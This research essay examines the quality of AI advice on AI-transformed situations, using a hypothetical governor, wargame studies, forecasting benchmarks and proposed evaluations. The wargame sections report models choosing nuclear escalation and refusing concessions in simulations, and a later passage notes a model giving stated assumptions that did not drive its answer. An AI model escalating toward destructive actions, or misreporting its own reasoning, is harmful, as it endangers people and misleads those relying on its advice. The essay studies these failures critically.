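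In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had one model at a time play all eight nations in an invented world for 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a fixed list, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models, all long since superseded, ten times from each of three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack.

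They sorted the actions into six levels of severity and scored them with the formula

$$s_x = 2^x - 4$$

where *x* runs from 1 for de-escalation to 6 for nuclear use. A conciliatory act therefore scores −2, a violent one 28 and a nuclear one 60, and it takes thirty conciliatory acts to cancel one nuclear strike. A nation's score for the day is the sum over its actions. The table gives the results from the neutral starting point.

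| Model | Average score | Violent actions, non-nuclear | Nuclear actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Claude 2 | 4.8 | 0.03% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 4.4 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4, base model | 19.1 | 5.7% | 7.1% |

None of the models significantly de-escalated over the 14 days from any starting point, and all of them built up their armed forces. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score jumped by more than half in a single day. A high score doesn't necessarily mean violence, because many mildly assertive acts can add up to a higher score than an occasional attack. From the neutral start, GPT-4 took no violent actions but scored twice as high as Llama 2.

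The base model's 7% also looks less warlike when compared with chance. If two of the 27 listed actions were nuclear, a model choosing at random would pick one of them about 7% of the time. The base model's stated reasoning was often nonsense. In one case it was the opening text of *Star Wars*, about rebel spaceships and the Death Star, after which the nation proposed peace negotiations. Fiction appeared in the output, but it's hard to see any connection between the plot and the decision.

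Rivera and colleagues were surprised that the models de-escalated so little, since people in similar games tend to be more cautious. They suggest that scholars of international relations mostly study how conflicts escalate, and that models trained on their work may have learned to favor escalation, though they say this needs testing. If they are right, the tendency would come from reporting bias in serious non-fiction, not from novels.

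Another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine* by Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, compared models with national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, were very sensitive to how the scenario was framed, and failed to reflect meaningful differences between opponents.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

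Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders in 21 games against each other or copies of themselves. The two fictional states loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Each option had a number between −95 and 1,000, but the models saw only written descriptions.

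Payne reports that models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area, in 95% of the games. In 76% of them, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning one on the enemy's cities. No model chose any of the eight options involving a concession or withdrawal. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of the choices. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

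GPT-5.2 escalated much further and won more often when the scenario had a deadline. Without one, the highest level it reached in a game was typically 175 (moving tactical weapons forward), and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, its typical maximum was 900, and it won six of eight games. The governor's ninety days are also a deadline, so this result would matter to her if it carried over to advice.

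The 95% figure appears to count every action numbered 450 or higher as nuclear use, but threats against cities are numbered 850 and 950, above a limited strike at 450. Claude once chose the threat at 850 because it saw this as "staying below actual nuclear use". The figure may therefore include some games in which a model had only made a threat.

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more aggressive one. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 such accidents and objects that the totals for the models' behaviour include them. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars were accidents of this kind. Payne says this too, and notes that Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war.

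Payne calls the rate of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, but the game had to have a winner, unlike the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev faced. The study had no human players for comparison, so we don't know what retired generals would have done under the same rules.

The news site Axios headlined its report *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), although GPT-5.2 reached the level for nuclear use in only one of the six games it played without a deadline. *When the world's at stake*, an article in the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, observes that Payne's paper is more carefully qualified than most of the headlines suggest.

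### Did the literature cause the escalation?

Payne considers whether the models learned from Cold War writing that treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, an explanation close to the one from Rivera and colleagues. He also suggests that the models lack the fear that restrained human leaders. But the rules of the game, the roles and the wording of the scenarios could each also have produced escalation.

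The rules of Payne's game reward it directly. With some exceptions, the territory a side gains in a turn follows

$$\Delta T \propto a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{opponent}}$$

where *a* is the hidden number of each side's action. If the opponent launches a major conventional assault (80), limited air strikes (60) lose ground and moving nuclear weapons forward (175) gains it. A symbolic concession (−5) loses more than the air strikes. Threats against cities count as only 350 until one side has used a nuclear weapon, and in full after that, so the rules give an extra reward for crossing the line. The models didn't see the numbers, but they did see how the territory changed after each turn. Payne finds the refusal to make concessions puzzling, yet it is what one would expect from a player who wants to win and has noticed the pattern.

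The rules of these games can't fully explain why models escalate. When GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. Claude and Gemini reached 850 in the same scenario within 16 turns. In the game that Rivera and colleagues designed, the models built up their forces even though they never saw the escalation scores and disarmament improved a nation's political stability.

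Older computer wargames also tended to escalate. Rivera and colleagues cite John Emery (2021), who found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use. The proposed reason was that the programs gave too little weight to the moral consequences of war. Those programs hadn't learned from books about escalation, so a game can tend towards war without the influence of such books.

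The models may also have been role-playing. One of Payne's leaders came with a biography that described him as unpredictable, dramatic and willing to take risks. Claude, playing this leader, relied on its "unpredictable reputation" in the first turn, before it had taken any action. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style with each. This shows that the biography didn't determine the outcome, but it could still have had some effect.

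*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) tested the effect of a role more directly. Two models led fictional countries that both wanted the same province, and they could propose any action instead of choosing from a list. A "dove" was told to avoid war at all costs, while a "hawk" was told to pursue a national goal even if it meant war. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two doves, 4 of 20 with one of each and 14 of 20 with two hawks. An earlier study with fixed menus had concluded that models were inadequate at reflecting players' backgrounds, so the format may matter. A third model decided what happened, with instructions to weave both plans into a "cohesive narrative", which might have made war more likely because it is more dramatic than peace.

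Some of Payne's scenarios come close to telling the model to use nuclear weapons. In one, success requires "decisive nuclear action" before the opponent can strike. In another, the nation faces annihilation and "all options must be considered". Both scenarios have deadlines, so this wording may explain part of the change in GPT-5.2, and Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the rest of the scenarios. However, GPT-5.2 also reached the level for nuclear use in both of its games about mining rights, a scenario that has a winner-takes-all deadline but doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

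Rivera and colleagues tested seven changes to their prompt on three of the models. No change significantly affected the average escalation score. But GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions when the nations had no goals, and perhaps also when the prompt described the scenario as a simulation without real consequences. With ten runs per version, the tests could easily have missed moderate effects.

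War on the Rocks describes two further games that support the same conclusion. In both, two nuclear-armed states played by AI, with an old border dispute, set their own agendas and avoided war, even after one of them received new tactical nuclear weapons. The organisers had expected escalation because of the earlier studies. Two games are weak evidence, but they suggest that a model with no instruction to win may try to avoid war.

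Hogan and Brennen's experiment does the most to separate the effect of what models have read from the effect of the roles they are given. They changed the players' goals and kept the crisis the same, so differences in what the models had read can't explain why two hawks fought so much more often than two doves. Lamparth and colleagues found that some models escalate more than people do in the same game. The literature might still explain that difference, because the people and the models face the same rules.

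To test that, researchers would have to change the training text. They could train one copy of a model on histories of crises that ended in a settlement and another on theories of escalation, then give both the same post-training. Both copies would play under two sets of rules, one that rewards the more aggressive side and one that rewards an agreement. If the copies differed under both sets of rules, that would be good evidence for the conjecture. If only the rules made a difference, that would be evidence against it.

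The researchers should also have each copy advise a human leader instead of playing one, since nearly all these results concern how models act. A model may bluff an opponent in a game and still give its own side an honest assessment. For the governor, the results are mainly a reason to word instructions carefully. If she asks the assistant to act as a ruthless negotiator, or writes that she can't afford to look weak, its advice might change even though the facts of her case are the same.

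### Business strategy has plenty of records

Models may give poor advice even when they can learn from many real cases. Business strategy is well documented, because companies publish accounts, journalists follow them and business schools turn their decisions into case studies. Yet in 2026, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina reported that models tend to give "trendslop", their term for advice that follows management fashion. They gave seven models seven forced choices about strategy, in about 15,000 simulations. The answers clustered on the fashionable options, and information about the company's situation changed them little.

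With about 300 simulations for each combination of model and choice, the results are unlikely to be due to luck. But the simulations covered only seven choices, and repeating them doesn't show how models would answer other choices.

Forced choices may also exaggerate the effect. Suppose a model slightly favors a distinctive product over a low price for a certain company, by 55 to 45. In a free answer, it might describe the advantages of both and say what the decision depends on. If it has to name one and always gives its most probable answer, it will name the distinctive product every time. Three hundred identical answers would then look like a fixed belief, even though the preference was weak.

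A fashionable option, such as the AI recommended in top-five lists, can also be the right one, so the small effect of context is more worrying than the clustering. If a distinctive product suits 60% of companies, an adviser who always recommends one will be right 60% of the time but can't help a company find out whether it is in the other 40%.

A model can learn from many recorded cases and still give advice that doesn't fit the situation, perhaps partly because of reporting bias. An article about a successful company often credits its strategy and leaves out the competitors that tried the same thing and failed. A model could read thousands of such articles and learn which strategies people admire, but very little about when those strategies work.

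This matters for attempts to improve advice like the governor's. Suppose fifty provinces go through the same transformation over the next decade, and consultants write enthusiastically about the ten that did best. Future models would have real cases to learn from, but they might still recommend whatever those ten had in common, even if the other forty had done it too.

### Why agreement among models is weak confirmation

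Asking assistants from three different companies would help the governor only if they made different mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were known. The errors, measured as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), had an average correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The models may have learned some of the answers in training, but the correlation was 0.78 without the questions where this seemed likely.

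When errors are correlated, averaging several forecasts removes less of the error. If *k* forecasters have errors of equal size with a correlation of *ρ* between each pair, their average is as good as that of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent forecasters. For three models and a correlation of 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. Spiro gives a slightly higher figure of 1.3, but either way the second and third opinions add little.

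The correlation is weaker evidence that the models share the same biases, because part of it comes from how Spiro defines an error. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and each answers 50%, with independent random variation of about ten points. If half the events happen, both forecasters are about 50 points too low on those events and about 50 points too high on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of 0.96, although they share no information and no bias. Spiro compares the models' 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research, but that comparison is fair only if the earlier research measured errors in the same way.

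The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by between 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The bias was largest for technology, at about 25 points, though this figure comes from only 24 questions. Before ChatGPT appeared, human forecasters on Metaculus had overestimated "yes" for technology by the same amount. Spiro takes this as a sign that the models inherited the bias from human writing. Reporting bias may be part of the reason. The three models date from 2024, so newer models may have smaller or different biases.

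A simple calculation shows what the governor could conclude from agreement. Suppose that signing and refusing seem equally good to her at first, and that each assistant picks the better option 70% of the time. If all three recommend signing and they make their mistakes independently, the probability that signing is better is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3 + 0.3^3} \approx 0.93$$

If the three assistants give the same answer for the same reasons in 70% of cases and judge independently in the rest, the probability falls to 73%, barely more than she would have had from a single assistant.

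These figures are only illustrative, and the real overlap on a question like hers could differ from the overlap on Metaculus. It could well be larger, since the assistants have no records of similar provinces that might correct a shared assumption. Disagreement between the assistants may be more useful to her than agreement. If two recommend signing and the third objects that the firm books its profits abroad, she shouldn't simply side with the majority when she can ask the tax office whether the objection is true.

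## Testing and improving the advice

Researchers could find out why the governor's assistant recommended signing by changing one thing at a time, either in her message or in the model's training, and comparing the answers. *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion* calls for this kind of work under the name "Epistemic Virtue Evals", meaning tests of whether an AI system has the reasoning habits people want in a trusted adviser. The three tests described next are proposals that nobody has run on advice about situations transformed by AI, though parts of them have precedents.

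### The same loss from a different cause

For the first test, researchers would write two versions of the governor's message. In one, AI systems take over most of the province's clerical work within a year. In the other, a trade agreement lets employers move the same work to offices abroad. Both versions would include the same fall in receipts, the same ninety days, a warning that the work won't return, and an offer from the company that now does the work to run the benefits office. If the trade version left out the offer, the two governors would need different advice and the comparison would fail.

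Each model would answer ten paraphrases of each version twenty times. Editors would split the replies into single recommendations and replace words such as "software" and "overseas office" with neutral ones, so that raters couldn't easily tell the versions apart. Two raters would then mark each recommendation for tropes, such as a hidden motive or a lone founder, and note whether any fact in the message supports it. Some recommendations will still reveal the version, so the raters should also guess it. Researchers could then check whether the result depends on the obvious cases.

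If models have a story prior about AI, unsupported tropes should be more common in the AI version than in the trade version. Suppose 30% of 200 AI answers contain one, compared with 10% of 200 trade answers. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 8, or somewhat more because answers to the same paraphrase resemble one another. Equal rates, even high ones, would count against a story prior about AI, because the model would then be dramatising crises in general.

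*Poli-Bias* (2026) set a precedent by comparing how seven models treated different countries in matched prompts about political conflicts. It used control pairs to measure how much the answers would vary anyway, and all seven models showed larger differences on the main pairs. But in 22.3% of those main pairs, Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for one country and not the other. A model might similarly accept the trade shock but tell the governor that no AI could replace her clerks so quickly. Researchers should count such replies separately, because doubting the premise is different from answering with a plot about a scheming machine.

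Researchers who invent both cases may also add the drama themselves. Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *SocietyBench* by starting from five real events, including the American dispute over TikTok. They replaced every name and shifted all the dates in each event by the same amount, up to 180 days. They then had three models try to identify each event, and released it only if none could name it with high confidence. A team could disguise a real town's loss of jobs to foreign competition in the same way, then change only the cause to make the AI version.

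### Models that have read less about AI

The second test would put both versions to the models that Tice and colleagues trained with and without most text about AI. They have released the models openly, which saves other researchers a lot of money, since training each one took about 20,000 hours of work by an H100, a chip made for AI. If *s* is the share of answers that contain an unsupported trope, the result to look at is

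$$G = (s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{trade}})_{\text{unfiltered}} - (s_{\text{AI}} - s_{\text{trade}})_{\text{filtered}}$$

Subtracting the trade version removes general differences between the models, such as one writing more dramatically about everything. If the gap between the AI and trade versions is 20 points in the unfiltered model and 5 in the filtered one, *G* is 15 points. That would be evidence that text about AI puts tropes into advice. If the unfiltered model had a clear gap but *G* was close to zero, the tropes would probably come from elsewhere.

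Even a large *G* wouldn't show that novels were responsible, because the filter also removed news, research and safety writing. To test that, researchers would need another model, trained on everything except fiction about AI. *G* could also be large because a model trained on little text about AI may ignore the AI in the message and treat the case as a recession. The tropes would then disappear only because the ordinary-times default had replaced them. To detect this, the raters should also count how often each model advises the clerks to retrain for other office jobs.

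### Facts that should change the advice

The third test adds one fact at a time to the governor's message. Specialists in public finance and procurement would agree beforehand on what each fact should change.

| Added fact | What should change |
|---|---|
| The firm books its profits abroad | Any plan to tax those profits |
| Auditors found that the software only processes forms | Any search for a hidden purpose |
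| Half of the fall in receipts is a late payment | The size and urgency of a new tax |
| The province can end the contract at a month's notice and will keep its own staff | Any refusal based on dependence on the firm |
| The firm's founder never appears in public | Nothing |

The score would be the share of relevant facts that change the recommendation they should change, minus the share of irrelevant facts that change any recommendation. Researchers would also repeat the unaltered message to measure how much the answers vary by chance. If the model keeps looking for hidden motives after the audit, or starts looking when the founder turns out to be a recluse, that would be evidence of a story prior. Advice that changes as the specialists predicted would be evidence against one. If the model recommends signing regardless of the facts, a promotional prior is more likely.

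Romasanta, Thomas and Levina did something similar for business strategy and found that details about a company changed models' choices little. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a forecasting test that scores the evidence and reasoning behind an answer as well as the outcome, could provide a further check. Scoring the reasoning separately would catch a reply that quotes the audit and then ignores it.

### Supplying real records

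Most of the evidence about remedies comes from forecasting, because researchers can score a forecast once the event has happened. The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score,

$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

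Letting a model search for evidence is the best-supported remedy. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) gave eight recent models 287 questions dated 1 July 2026 and let them find only material published before then. They converted Brier scores to a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Search improved all eight models, by 3.4 points on average, and the best reached 57 to 58. The models that read the most pages gained the most. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without search, but it read less than one page per question and gained only 2.4 points.

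*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models tested. However, it excluded questions for which its news archive held too little evidence, and it would probably have excluded the governor's question as a whole. The models' forecasts also improved about ten times as much between dates with the most new evidence as between dates with the least. Search may therefore help the governor much more with tax law or contracts than with what happens after AI replaces a province's clerks.

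News can also make forecasts worse. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models the same questions with and without up to ten news snippets. With the news, the models' average accuracy rose from 47% to 59% in finance but fell from 68% to 58% in technology. Each category had only 25 questions, and GPT-5, the newest model, did equally well on technology with and without news. *CHAIN* (2026) also reports that the gains from retrieval vary.

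Karkar and Chopra give examples of news misleading a model's forecasts. One model correctly thought it unlikely that American tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its forecast after reading headlines that such a rise was likely. In another example, the question was when applications would open for MATS, an academic programme, but the model answered about the Mid-America Trucking Show because the news snippets were mostly about that. A search for the governor's "benefits office" could similarly return pages about software for employee benefits. A model could also read a report of what the firm plans to automate and forecast that it will succeed.

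The most common danger for her is probably applying correct evidence to the wrong case, a mistake that Wang, Wang and Deng also found. Figures on how fast tax receipts recovered after past recessions may be accurate and still mislead her. On about a quarter of the questions in Wang, Wang and Deng's study, the models did worse on average than they would have by always answering 50%, with or without search.

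Published material also covers some needs more than others. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide social budgets for Spain and Germany. It concludes that the models mirrored public debate, which focuses far more on housing and youth unemployment than on pensions and healthcare. More search results might repeat that imbalance, so the governor should attach her own spending figures.

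### Asking for several historical comparisons

History helps most when there is a long series of comparable outcomes. Wang (2026), in *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, tested a simple rule based on how often a figure rose over similar periods in the past, which requires at least 20 past outcomes. Over 16 sets of questions, the rule's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.184, compared with 0.205 for an imitation of a system in which several AI agents combine their forecasts. The imitation was a fixed program, so this result doesn't show how well a chatbot chooses its own comparisons. The rule did worse on some kinds of economic statistics.

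The governor has no set of 20 transformed provinces, but she has years of monthly tax receipts. Past figures may at least correct the size of a model's estimates. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used a model to simulate how much traders would disagree after European Central Bank press conferences, and compared this with actual market volatility. Adding historical context to the prompt reduced the average error by about 19% for two-year interest rates and 41% for ten-year rates. But the model identified the same press conferences as uncertain with or without the history. Old contracts might similarly improve the governor's estimate of how far costs will overrun without showing which contract is risky.

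Telling a model to think of precedents has done little to make its forecasts more accurate. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 additions to a plain prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. The table gives the estimated effects of some of these additions. A negative number means a more accurate forecast.

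| Instruction added to the prompt | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| State the sources of uncertainty | −0.005 |
| Use several groups of comparable cases | −0.004 |
| Reason by analogy | −0.002 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

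In the main analysis, only the last of these effects was statistically significant, and it made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis found small benefits from the first two. In a second study, combining several instructions didn't reliably help either. Newer models may respond differently, but there is no good evidence that asking for several comparisons makes a forecast more accurate.

Models may also choose poor comparisons. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark on which models recognised analogies between stories that looked alike but struggled when the similarity was below the surface. If another province full of offices lost jobs that later came back, an oil-dependent state whose wells have run dry may be a better guide for the governor. *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives* (2026) found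 that models' analogies were inconsistent when the instructions or the form of the input changed.

Some of the history that a model recalls may be false. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models about 100 past events from before their training cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall, but Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash were wrong about almost all of the political events they claimed to recall. An assistant should therefore link each precedent to a document that the governor's staff can open.

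People can also pick historical examples to suit a conclusion. An adviser who favours the firm can cite a town that prospered after welcoming a new industry, and an opponent can cite one that depended on a single employer and collapsed. The governor can make this harder by asking the assistant to state its criteria before it names any place. For example, it could look for governments that lost at least 5% of their revenue within two years and didn't get it back. It should then list both the cases that turned out well and those that turned out badly, and for each one, name the difference from the governor's situation most likely to make the comparison fail. This is worth doing even if it isn't proven to improve accuracy, because it makes a biased selection easier to notice.

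### Asking for the assumptions

The closest evidence on asking for assumptions comes from the two instructions about scenarios and uncertainty in the table above, and neither clearly improved forecasts. A better reason to ask is that other people can check a stated assumption. The treasury can examine the claim that "receipts will recover within two years", but the advice to "use the reserves for now" relies on that claim without stating it.

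However, a model can list assumptions that had no effect on its answer. In Softcoded's blog experiment, GPT supported the same forecast with opposite histories. The governor can check for this by reversing one assumption in a new conversation and asking again. If the assistant still recommends the reserves after she writes that receipts will never recover, the stated assumption wasn't the real reason.

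She should always test the assumption that the latest trend will continue. The models in *SocietyBench* overestimated the probability that the current story would continue in the near future. A simple program that made forecasts from the past week's events scored only 54, well below every model, on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Her assistant might assume that next year will bring as much automation as last year. It should also describe what she would do if the change stopped now or spread to accountants and teachers.

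### Adding synthetic case studies to training

Developers could also write detailed cases about transformed provinces and add them to a model's training, but nobody has tested whether this improves advice. Synthetic documents can change how a model behaves. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding them to pretraining lowered average scores on ordinary ability tests by at most four percentage points. Anthropic's training on difficult ethical advice also suggests that examples of careful reasoning can affect behaviour in new settings.

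Some direct evidence supports training on real events. Ye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on a larger model's research into 1,028 events whose outcomes were known. On later events, the small model's accuracy rose from 35% to 43%, and its Brier score, which here sums the errors across all possible outcomes, improved from 0.924 to 0.749. Spreading the probability evenly over all outcomes would have scored 0.771, so training mostly took the model from much worse than an even spread to slightly better. The trained model also used its tools more than twice as often, which may explain much of the gain.

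Synthetic cases can't be checked against known outcomes. If the people who write them believe that a tax on automation always works, a model trained on a thousand of their cases may recommend it with great confidence. The cases would still be speculation about the future, even if they read like audit reports. If several companies used the same collection, their assistants would also be more likely to make the same errors.

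Developers could reduce this risk by using the cases to teach a method. In each case, the governor would find out who receives the gains, what the law allows her to tax and which steps she can undo, but the policies that succeed would vary. Disguised real cases would be better where they exist. Removing speculative text from the training data is a poor substitute for either, because most of what remains describes a world that AI has not yet changed. A model trained only on that text would be even more likely to keep to the ordinary-times default.

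### A better answer for the governor

The following answers were written to illustrate what the remedies would do. Suppose the province used to collect 20 billion a year, including 8 billion in income tax. It has lost a fifth of its income tax, or 1.6 billion a year, and has reserves of 2.4 billion. Employers pay the firm 4 billion a year.

The governor attaches her monthly receipts, the tax law and the draft contract. She asks the assistant to look for official records on each part of the problem separately and to read the documents in full. She also asks it to choose comparisons by criteria set in advance, and to name the assumption that would most change each recommendation if it were wrong.

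| Subject | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | Use reserves until receipts recover | Use reserves for one year, and pass a replacement tax that brings in money within 18 months |
| New revenue | Tax the firm's profits | Tax payments to the firm, if the law allows, and find a broader tax for the rest |
| Clerks | Retrain them for other office jobs | Protect their incomes first, and pay for training only where employers have vacancies |
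| Benefits office | Sign for the whole province after a short demonstration | Let the firm run two of twelve districts, chosen by lot, for six months |
| Risk from the firm | Prepare for its systems to turn on the province | Keep enough staff and records to take the work back |

The changes to the revenue advice come mainly from the records. The tax law and the firm's accounts show that the province can't tax profits booked abroad. A 10% tax on the 4 billion that employers pay the firm would raise 0.4 billion, a quarter of the gap, if they kept paying as much. Filling the whole gap would take a 40% rate, which might drive employers away or lead them to disguise the payments. The assistant therefore has to look for a broader tax as well.

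The comparisons change the estimate of how long the reserves have to last. Borrowing for two years would have been enough in places where the lost income came back, but would only have postponed the cuts where it didn't. The governor doesn't know which kind of place hers is, but her reserves cover the gap for 18 months and a new tax may take a year to pass. She can start work on the tax now and include a clause that delays it if receipts recover by half before it takes effect.

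Asking the assistant to state its assumptions changes the contract it recommends. Its first answer assumed that a successful demonstration would carry over to every district, and that the province could take the work back if it didn't. The revised answer recommends testing the first assumption and paying to protect the second. It leaves out any estimate of how quickly the firm's systems will improve, because the assistant found only forecasts and the plan doesn't depend on one.

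Nobody has shown that advice revised in this way leads to better decisions, because the experiments scored forecasts, not policies. The district trial would provide some of that evidence. Because the province would choose the two districts by lot, officials could compare wrongly rejected claims, waiting times and costs there with those in the other ten. Two districts are too few to support firm conclusions, but if the governor published the figures, the next province to receive such an offer would have a real case to consult.
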